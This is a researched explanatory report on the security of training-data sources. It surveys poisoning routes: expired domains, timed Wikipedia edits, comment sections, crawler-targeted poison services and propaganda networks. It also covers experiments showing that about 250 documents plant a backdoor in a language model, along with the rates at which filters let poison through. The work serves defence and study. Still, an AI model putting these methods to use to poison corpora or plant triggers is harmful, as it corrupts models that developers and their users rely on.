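# Licensed versus Scraped Training Data as a Security Choice

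## What licensed, contracted and scraped training data are

A developer trains a large language model by gathering a very large body of text, called the corpus, and adjusting the model until it predicts well how the text continues. The corpus shapes what the model later writes, so anyone who can get text into the corpus has some influence, usually tiny, over the model.

Developers obtain text in three ways. Scraped data is copied from public websites by a program called a crawler, without an agreement with the site. Licensed data comes under an agreement with whoever holds the rights or runs the platform. Contracted data comes from paid workers who write, label or rate material to order, usually through a vendor. The choice between them affects security as well as copyright and payment. Licensed data may be safer than scraped data because it comes from a named company, while anybody can put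 up a web page. But a developer that buys from only a few companies also gives an attacker a short list of places to break into.

### From web page to model

Commercial developers publish little about how they build a corpus, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of crawled web pages. They extracted the readable text from each page, then used rules to filter out addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and text that was not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about two thirds of which were exact copies of others in the pool. Removing these and then the near-copies (keeping the version with the latest crawl date)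 left 9.7 billion documents, about one in twenty-six of the original number.

The team then divided the pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality with a classifier, a small program trained to favour text resembling question-and-answer and chat collections. They chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times, and the worst were left out. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1 per cent came from Common Crawl, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs, and most of the rest from computer code. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes much the same sequence for Common Crawl, with a block on known malicious domains.

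These filters remove a lot of junk, but they do not establish who wrote a page or whether it is true. A well-written false page on an ordinary domain could pass all of them, and a high quality score would then put extra copies of it in the training data.

Pretraining, the training on the big mix, gives the model its general command of language and facts. Fine-tuning covers the later, smaller stages that shape behaviour, which for Olmo 3 included training on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Between the two, Ettinger and colleagues placed a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. They used a source in pretraining only if it was large enough to make a difference there, and kept small, valuable sources for midtraining. A small licensed archive would therefore go into midtraining, where each document makes up about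 sixty times as large a share of the mix as in pretraining.

It is harder to see where the three kinds of data enter a leading commercial model, though European law now requires some disclosure. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the scraped data consists of Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI answered "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives closed to the public. It also obtained private datasets from third parties, and its vendors and hired professionals created data representing real office work. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answered "yes" to licences, private third-party datasets, Common Crawl and its own crawler. Anthropic also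 contracts workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, according to the system card (the technical report accompanying a release) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models.

Both companies have added licensed and contracted data to their scraped data rather than replacing it. How much of each they use is not public, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require them to disclose it. The template requires less detail about licensed data than about scraped data, on the grounds that rightsholders already know about the deals they are party to. Even for scraped data, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

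### Poisoning, backdoors and contamination

Poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the model behaves. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, describes a scenario in which a competitor writes false documents so that a model trained on them will repeat the falsehoods.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs until a request contains the trigger, and then write code with a security hole. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, class backdoors as a special case of poisoning and note that the same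 attempt has different implications in pretraining text and in fine-tuning data. It therefore matters which stage of training a supplier's data is used for.

Attacks also differ in how much poisoned text they need. A fixed-count attack works once the corpus contains a certain number of poisoned documents, however large the corpus is. Experimenters have planted simple backdoors with about 250. A share-dependent attack, such as one meant to make a model give a false account of a well-documented event, works only if poisoned text makes up a large enough share of the corpus's text on that subject. Adding good text on the subject therefore weakens only share-dependent attacks.

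Contamination is unwanted material, such as AI-written text, fabricated research, test questions or simple errors, that gets into training data without an attacker. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces one such error. When two journal papers from the 1950s were digitised, "vegetative" in one column ran into "electron" in the next, producing the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation slip, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew of the models'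 training sets and judged Common Crawl the most likely source.

### Licensed is one thing, checked is another

A licence determines who may use a text, not whether anyone examined it before publication. Both licensed and unlicensed sources include some texts that were examined and some that were not.

| | Edited before publication | Not edited |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensed** | The Associated Press text archive, part of which OpenAI licensed in 2023 | Reddit users' posts, which Reddit agreed in 2024 to supply to Google |
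| **Scraped** | Academic PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues crawled for Olmo 3 | Reddit users' comments, which Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped |

Reddit appears twice in the right-hand column. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in language-model security research, names Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub as places where anyone can upload anonymously, which makes quality and safety hard to ensure. A licence with Reddit gives the developer permission to use the comments and a company to complain to, but the people who wrote them remain just as anonymous.

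Training data can be both scraped and edited, as in the collection of PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues gathered without signing contracts for them. Their crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, obeyed robots.txt files and did not bypass paywalls. It collected 238 million PDFs, of which the team kept 108 million. At one stage the team discarded 4.9 per cent of the remaining documents because they held personal information unfit for a training set. The quality of editing varies, since repositories also hold manuscripts that no journal has reviewed, but a good part of the material was still checked by more people than most forum posts are.

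Edited text can also contain errors. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got past reviewers and editors at several journals before a Russian chemist noticed it. When it appeared in a 2024 paper whose senior author was an Elsevier editor, Elsevier at first defended the wording. The phrase began as a scanning error in an edited journal, so a developer who had paid to license those scans would have received the same error.

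Contracted data belongs in the licensed row because an agreement covers it. Its column depends on whether either the vendor or the developer reviews what the workers submit.

### Who handles the text on the way

"Supplier" here means any party a developer relies on for data, whether a publisher, platform, broker, contractor firm or crawl archive. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) offers a way to sort these parties by role. Data creators write, label or record the material. Hosts store it and make it available, sometimes without knowing that it is part of a dataset. Aggregators define what belongs in a collection. Users select collections and train models on them. An organisation may fill several roles or share a role with others.

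How much a licence settles depends on how many of the roles of creator, host and aggregator the signatory fills. For a scraped Reddit comment, the creator is a member of the public, the host is Reddit, and the aggregator is Common Crawl or the developer's own crawling team. The creator may never have heard of the aggregator. When a news agency licenses its archive, the reporters, storage and selection are mostly inside the organisation that signs the contract. A contractor firm likewise knows, or ought to know, which of its workers wrote what. When a forum licenses its posts, however, the contract binds the forum but not the people who wrote them.

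The same scheme helps with provenance, the record of where a document came from and what was done to it. This record is easy to keep when one party creates, stores and collects the data, but on the open web it breaks each time the data changes hands. Sheh and Geappen give the example of an attacker who re-registers an expired domain that a dataset still links to, and so becomes a creator the next time someone downloads the dataset.

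### Two claims about contracts

One argument for contracts is that they bring known, accountable sources. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls the poisoning of web-scale training sets "increasingly practical" and links the danger to sources becoming more decentralised. Sheh and Geappen support the case for contracts with a comparison to processed food. A tin carries a maker's name and a batch number, so if it is contaminated, the maker can recall the batch, warn the ingredient's supplier and work out who is liable. A data contract could provide for all of this. A developer can delete a bad batch from its corpus but cannot simply delete it from a model that has already learned from it, though knowing which batch was bad is still valuable.

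Some government advice takes a similar view. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and American agencies including the NSA and the FBI issued joint guidance that lists the data supply chain as a main area of risk. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, the agencies recommend hash checks, which compare a file's digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier, and formal certification by data providers. Such certification is possible only when the provider can be identified.

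The opposite claim is that contracts concentrate trust in suppliers worth attacking, and its defenders can cite the same guidance. The summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists data brokers and unvetted vendors alongside open datasets as possible sources of "maliciously crafted data". IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) defines poisoning as the work of an adversary "or malicious insider", and a contract with a supplier does not keep out an insider who works there. Supply-chain managers call a supplier with few alternatives a single point of failure, because its problems affect everyone who depends on it. If several developers buy from one archive or one contractor firm, a single break-in could reach them all. Developers might also inspect data they have paid for less closely than data from the web. Outside researchers could not make up for this, because they can search Common Crawl for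 a suspicious phrase but not a private archive.

The two claims are easiest to compare if licensed text replaces scraped text. If a developer adds licensed text to scraped text, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, attackers can still plant bad text on the web, and they can also try to plant it through the suppliers. The licensed text may still help against attacks that depend on the share of bad text on a subject, because it lowers that share. An attack through the web that needs only a fixed number of bad documents would work as well as before.

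Evidence for accountability would have to come from practice, including measurements showing less bad text in licensed corpora than in scraped ones of similar subject and size, contracts that require provenance records and notice of tampering, and cases in which a supplier caught a bad batch and its customers could remove it in time. A signed agreement alone is weak evidence, because it may cover only payment and copyright.

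Recorded break-ins or insider fraud at publishers, platforms and contractor firms would strengthen the claim that risk is concentrated, especially if the altered material reached customers. The claim would also be stronger if many developers shared the same few suppliers, or if an attacker needed so few documents that one compromised account could deliver them. It would be much weaker if corrupting a reputable supplier proved much harder than planting pages on the web and buyers caught most of the attempts.

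## How the open web lets bad text into a training set

Anyone can put text on the web, but it reaches a corpus only if a crawler visits the page and the text survives extraction and filtering. Research on poisoning long overlooked this stage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained that a vast literature assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data and studied the damage that would follow. They investigated whether an outsider could get anything into the data at all.

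### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues' first method works on collections that consist of links. LAION-400M, a collection for training image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. Each developer who uses it has to download the pictures, which may have changed since the list was compiled. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated from domain prices that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and the same share of another collection, COYO-700M.

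Old lists are the most exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. To check whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six domains from each, logged every request and returned an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model with 1,000 swapped pictures, 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, and it misclassified a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

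The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. In one dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving ads. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains where images had changed, so a careful attacker could have escaped notice.

The second method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism there within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that snapshot. The snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land shortly before the copy. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past snapshots and reversions that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English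 articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. The researchers call their estimate conservative, but concede that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below it.

The remedy for link collections is to publish a hash of each picture, so that the download program can discard any file that has changed. Six collections added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. The check also discards many harmless pictures, because sites resize and re-encode images. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three later collections still came out without hashes.

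For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors have time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Staff at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

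Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl. The archive stores what its crawler fetched, so every developer gets the same page, good or bad. Carlini and colleagues admit that there is no trusted original to compare such a page with, and no editor responsible for catching a bad one.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can get text into that archive without owning a website, because many sites publish what visitors write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections as a place to plant such text. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted text ends up in a corpus by multiplying three probabilities: that the page lets outsiders add text, that the text survives extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

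For the first they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. For the second they took those stored pages, replaced real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software that Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, relies on. It kept 71.9 per cent of them. For the third they applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, which comes to 5.5 per cent. The whole estimate is then

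0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent, about one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.)

The filters removed poisoned pages at about the same rate as unaltered ones. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time and pages with poisoned comments 5.5 per cent, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Survival also did not improve significantly when they had GPT-4.1 rewrite its comments over several rounds to get past the filters. Most of the removals seem to be due to problems elsewhere on the page. Filters of this kind score whole documents, and 37 words make little difference to the score.

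Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker could post comments on 0.13 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, and point out that this is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of documents in a filtered collection, which makes the comments look less important than they are. But the 0.13 per cent also assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, and many of those pages would not accept the comments. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comment sections, of which 84,429, under a quarter, let visitors post without an account. The appendix's page totals do not match those in the main text, so this fraction is only a guide. Counting only such pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03 per cent.

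At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would need around 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, about the number that has sufficed for a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million attempts and think automated commenting could manage it. An attacker would need fewer attempts if they skipped pages without comment sections, and more if spam filters and moderators blocked some of the comments. For ethical reasons, the researchers posted only to their own test sites, so how many comments a real site would let stand remains unknown. They also tested only one set of filters, and the large laboratories' crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's. It is also unclear whether a short comment on a long page affects a model as much as a document written for the purpose, although planted text of this sort did shift small models' preferences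 in the researchers' own training runs.

Advertisements turn out not to offer a similar opening, although anyone with money can place text on thousands of sites through an advertising exchange. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and did not find one text advertisement. In 92.9 per cent of cases, the stored page held an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and the archive's crawler does not run them. When a crawler that does run scripts was used on 10,000 pages, most slots filled, but three quarters of them loaded the advertisement inside a sealed frame that the page's own text does not include. The little readable text left was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

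Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison almost completely. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of documents. For text meant to make a model give harmful answers in response to a trigger, the harmful content survived 70 per cent of the time but the trigger only 6.7 per cent, so most of the backdoors would have no trigger. Plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent of documents. Paraphrasing is supposed to keep the meaning, so it is least able to remove false statements written in good English.

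Developers could keep out much of this text by removing comments before extraction, or by distrusting pages that let anyone post. They could also compare successive crawls of a page to find new text. Site owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. WordPress runs about 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its defaults would reach most of them. On many technical pages, though, removing the comments would also remove corrections to the article.

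### Poison aimed at scrapers

Some site owners try to spoil scraped data as a protest. Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, supplies faulty text and code that a website can serve to AI companies' crawlers in place of its own pages. Futurism, drawing on a report in The Register, quotes the project's aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies, but that insider is the only source for the claim. At launch, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether developers would filter out the faulty material.

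Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 by hand. The checkers found at least one defect in 68 per cent of the sample, mostly broken logic, along with misused programming functions and invented facts. One response is a fluent baseball report about a team that does not exist. The checkers found no defect in the other 32 per cent of the supposed poison.

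To learn how much of this reaches crawlers, Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit communities where opponents of AI exchange tools and picked out eight public addresses said to serve generated text. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from those addresses. Between January and June 2026, the archive had collected 564 distinct documents from three of the eight. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Another 495 came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that leads crawlers through an endless maze of nonsense pages, and 55 came from a similar maze built by a blogger. Two other sites, run by the maker of a third tool, accounted for 4,353 more.

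These are tiny numbers beside the roughly two billion pages that Common Crawl gathers in a month, and all 564 came from a site belonging to the tool's developer. The one independent installation of Poison Fountain that the researchers could identify did not appear in the archive. But the count is a minimum, because the service is hidden behind ordinary websites and writes a new text for each request, so nobody can search a crawl for known copies. The figures would also leave out any installation that its owner never mentioned on Reddit.

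The effect of poisoned text also depends on its purpose. Poison Fountain's documents are meant to make models worse in general rather than to plant a trigger, and the success of such an attack presumably depends on the poison's share of the training data. If so, 14 documents do nothing, and the project would need a volume of text that it shows no sign of reaching. On Reddit, the developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own forum, and data poisoning made up only 4.6 per cent of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues catalogued. Software that disguises artists' images was far more popular.

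The filtering results are worse for developers. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three published sets of text filters and ran the tools' output through them, along with ordinary web pages and genuine technical documentation for comparison.

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages found in Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
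| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the three filter sets kept Poison Fountain's text more often than an average crawled page, partly because most crawled pages are not in English. When a filter rejected the text, the reason was usually a rule about how many words contain letters, and that rule rejected even more of the genuine documentation. The DCLM filters rejected nearly all of the text, but they also reject nearly everything else. Changing only the page formatting of the blogger's maze moved its survival rate under the FineWeb filters between 16.4 and 91.9 per cent.

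StarCoder2's public code filters kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's programs and 95 per cent of real files from GitHub. Of the audited programs, 66.5 per cent were defective before filtering, and 65.2 per cent of those kept were defective. The filters take in code from repositories, not web pages, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the faulty programs to a repository. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and in each case the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions were within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

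The filters check form, so tidy writing is enough to get past them. Using language models to check the content is not an easy solution, at least with the six that Zhang and colleagues tried, which agreed with the human checkers far less than the humans agreed with each other. Running the code and looking up the functions it calls would catch some of the faults. Zhang and colleagues also suggest listing the addresses that these communities disclose and excluding those sites, which is easy but works only against people who publicize what they are doing.

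Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page that had made it into a finished training collection. They searched more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls behind FineWeb, a public collection. The page's text is nonsense, with the Red Sox playing the Dutch, but FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

Decoys do not have to contain false information. In *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a great many websites, announced an optional service that adds links to a chain of AI-written pages when it detects a crawler ignoring a site's instructions to stay out. Cloudflare chose true, science-related subjects for the pages to avoid spreading misinformation, and it hides the links from human visitors and verified crawlers. The links are meant to waste the crawler's effort and to identify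 it, since no person would follow them four pages deep. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation still described the service in August 2026.

A crawler that obeys the rules should never reach these pages, but one that doesn't will collect accurate but irrelevant AI text, which is contamination more than poison. It can also waste many requests. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into a maze made with Iocaine, another tarpit, and stopped it after 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still in the queue. An ordinary site of similar design ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

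### The Pravda network

A government can publish far more text than protesters can. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of websites spreading pro-Russian material in many languages, now known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that the network had more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy almost all their material from Russian state media and friendly commentators. Few people read them, and the American Sunlight Project, a group that tracks disinformation, concluded that they were meant for chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the group warned of "LLM grooming".

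People disagree about whether this works, often because they confuse two ways a web page can affect a chatbot. The model may have learned from the page in training, or the chatbot may find the page through a web search while answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts how a technology journalist published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a model to have been trained on the page, so the chatbots must have found it by searching, despite Schneier's title.

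The best-known figure on the Pravda network has the same weakness. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to propaganda in training data, but the chatbots could search the web, so the test cannot show whether the claims came from training data or from search results.

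*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the figure and the explanation. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from two countries, with repeats, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a disagreement. All but a few of the 34 citations were in answers to questions about very specific stories that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that searches return unreliable ones. They also fault NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to reject it.

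Their criticism of the 33 per cent figure is persuasive, but their conclusion that grooming is not happening goes further than the evidence. The network may be filling data voids deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target such voids on purpose. Their study of 13 questions, some of them taken from NewsGuard, could not settle the matter, as they more or less say. Like NewsGuard, they tested chatbots that search the web, so neither study reveals much about what the models had learned in training.

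DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined training data directly in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It searched Common Crawl for the network's English site and found about 40,000 archived pieces by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Common Crawl can therefore have supplied almost no English Pravda pages to the chatbot models on the market in spring 2025, although the companies' own crawlers may have collected them sooner.

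DFRLab then tested whether a model had absorbed material of this type. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the openings of articles and let it continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word the rest of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could reproduce none of the ones the researchers tried. They could not run the test on Pravda itself because most of its articles are newer than the model.

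DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true of the archive and, for the RT article, very probably of one model. But a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when answering questions, and nobody tested whether Llama's answers about Ukraine had changed. The audit does show that which text gets in depends a lot on luck. Glassbridge, a set of pro-Chinese sites, built its pages with scripts, so Common Crawl stored them without their text, for the same reason that it misses advertisements. Press releases on the same sites used plain text, and the model could recite one of them.

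Giving a model a false view of a war is a share-dependent attack. In English, 40,000 pages are few compared with the enormous amount of honest reporting, and duplicate removal usually discards copies of the same article, though it would miss translations. In a smaller language, or on an obscure story, the same number of pages could be most of the available text. Developers can also block the sites by name, which is much easier than spotting a single false comment. The TildeOpen team removed domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. They still had to filter Russian-language text by subject, because Russian law suppresses opposing views at home, so ordinary Russian websites lean the same way even without a network behind them.

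### Contamination that nobody planned

Crawlers now collect far more AI-written text than propaganda. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and used pages that predate chatbots to help correct for the software's errors. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly double the earlier pace.

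Pew Research Center (2026) used one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, on 490,000 English pages and arrived at a much lower number. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), it found strong signs of AI authorship on about a tenth of pages in July 2026, compared with Visokay and colleagues' 32.8 per cent for English pages. Part of this threefold gap must come from what the two studies count. Visokay and colleagues include text that a person wrote and a model revised, and they adjust for what the detector misses, whereas Pew reports the pages that the detector flagged. For pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew gives more than a third, but only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in its samples carry a publication date, so that figure rests on fewer pages.

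The two studies agree much more closely on where the text appears. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5 per cent of pages on .com addresses and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov, and Pew also finds it much more often on commercial sites than on either of those. It is most common on small sites that few others link to (27.5 per cent) and least common on the most heavily linked sites (11.6 per cent). A developer could therefore avoid much of it by choosing among scraped sites, without buying any data.

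AI-written text is often accurate, and a developer may want some of it; Olmo 3's filters favoured pages resembling chat collections. But nobody has checked most of it, and quality classifiers may score it higher than ordinary web pages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the DCLM classifier used alone rated 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. If that holds for machine-written prose in general, filtering for quality would raise the share of such prose in the corpus.

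Test questions also leak into training sets. Developers compare models on public sets of questions that people discuss online, and a model that has read the answers scores higher than its ability warrants. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that they had tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug had left some in. Test creators sometimes put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and delete them, but this fails if someone copies a question without the string. Searching for matching passages catches exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases.

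The most serious known case of contamination involved images. Carlini and colleagues mention that early critics had found explicit and racist material in LAION-400M. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that its larger successor, LAION-5B, linked to images of child sexual abuse, about a thousand of which outside organisations had confirmed. Developers had been training image generators on LAION-5B for more than a year. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, took it offline, and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups had helped it identify. Matching against these groups' lists finds only images that someone has already reported, and it doesn't remove the copies that developers had downloaded earlier.

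## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for simple backdoors, the percentage of training text that is poisoned hardly matters. Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage, often 0.1 per cent, which made large corpora look safe. In Olmo 3's final mix, 0.1 per cent would be almost 6 billion tokens.

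Such backdoors are therefore fixed-count attacks. In a share-dependent attack, doubling the honest text on the subject would double the number of poisoned documents needed.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

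The poisoned documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely options. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

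The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage in each run, once the model had read a similar number of poisoned documents.

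Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data. Because the largest models were also trained on the most text, the runs alone cannot show how much each factor contributed. Among the smaller models, though, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the poisoning.

A second experiment used a single model. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that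 success depends on how many separate adjustments include some poison.

The largest corpus in these experiments is small by commercial standards. In Olmo 3's mix, the same 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.000007 per cent, less than a twentieth of the smallest share at which the attack worked. Nothing in the trend suggests the attack would fail there, but nobody has tested this. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and it isn't very useful to them.

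### Fine-tuning, and whether the backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. According to the equation they fitted to these runs, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other equations would fit nearly as well, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the required number grows.

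The German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, at all three dataset sizes. The number also depends on the training settings. When the researchers cut the learning rate (how far each example moves the model) to a sixteenth, the attack needed 90 examples instead of 20. A single contract worker could still write 90 examples. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but add that its practicality has been studied less than that of poisoning the web.

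Later training can remove a backdoor. Pythia's faded slowly as the model was trained on more clean text. When the team put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. They also tried a stand-in for safety training, training the models on German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and longer training of this kind brought Pythia's almost to zero.

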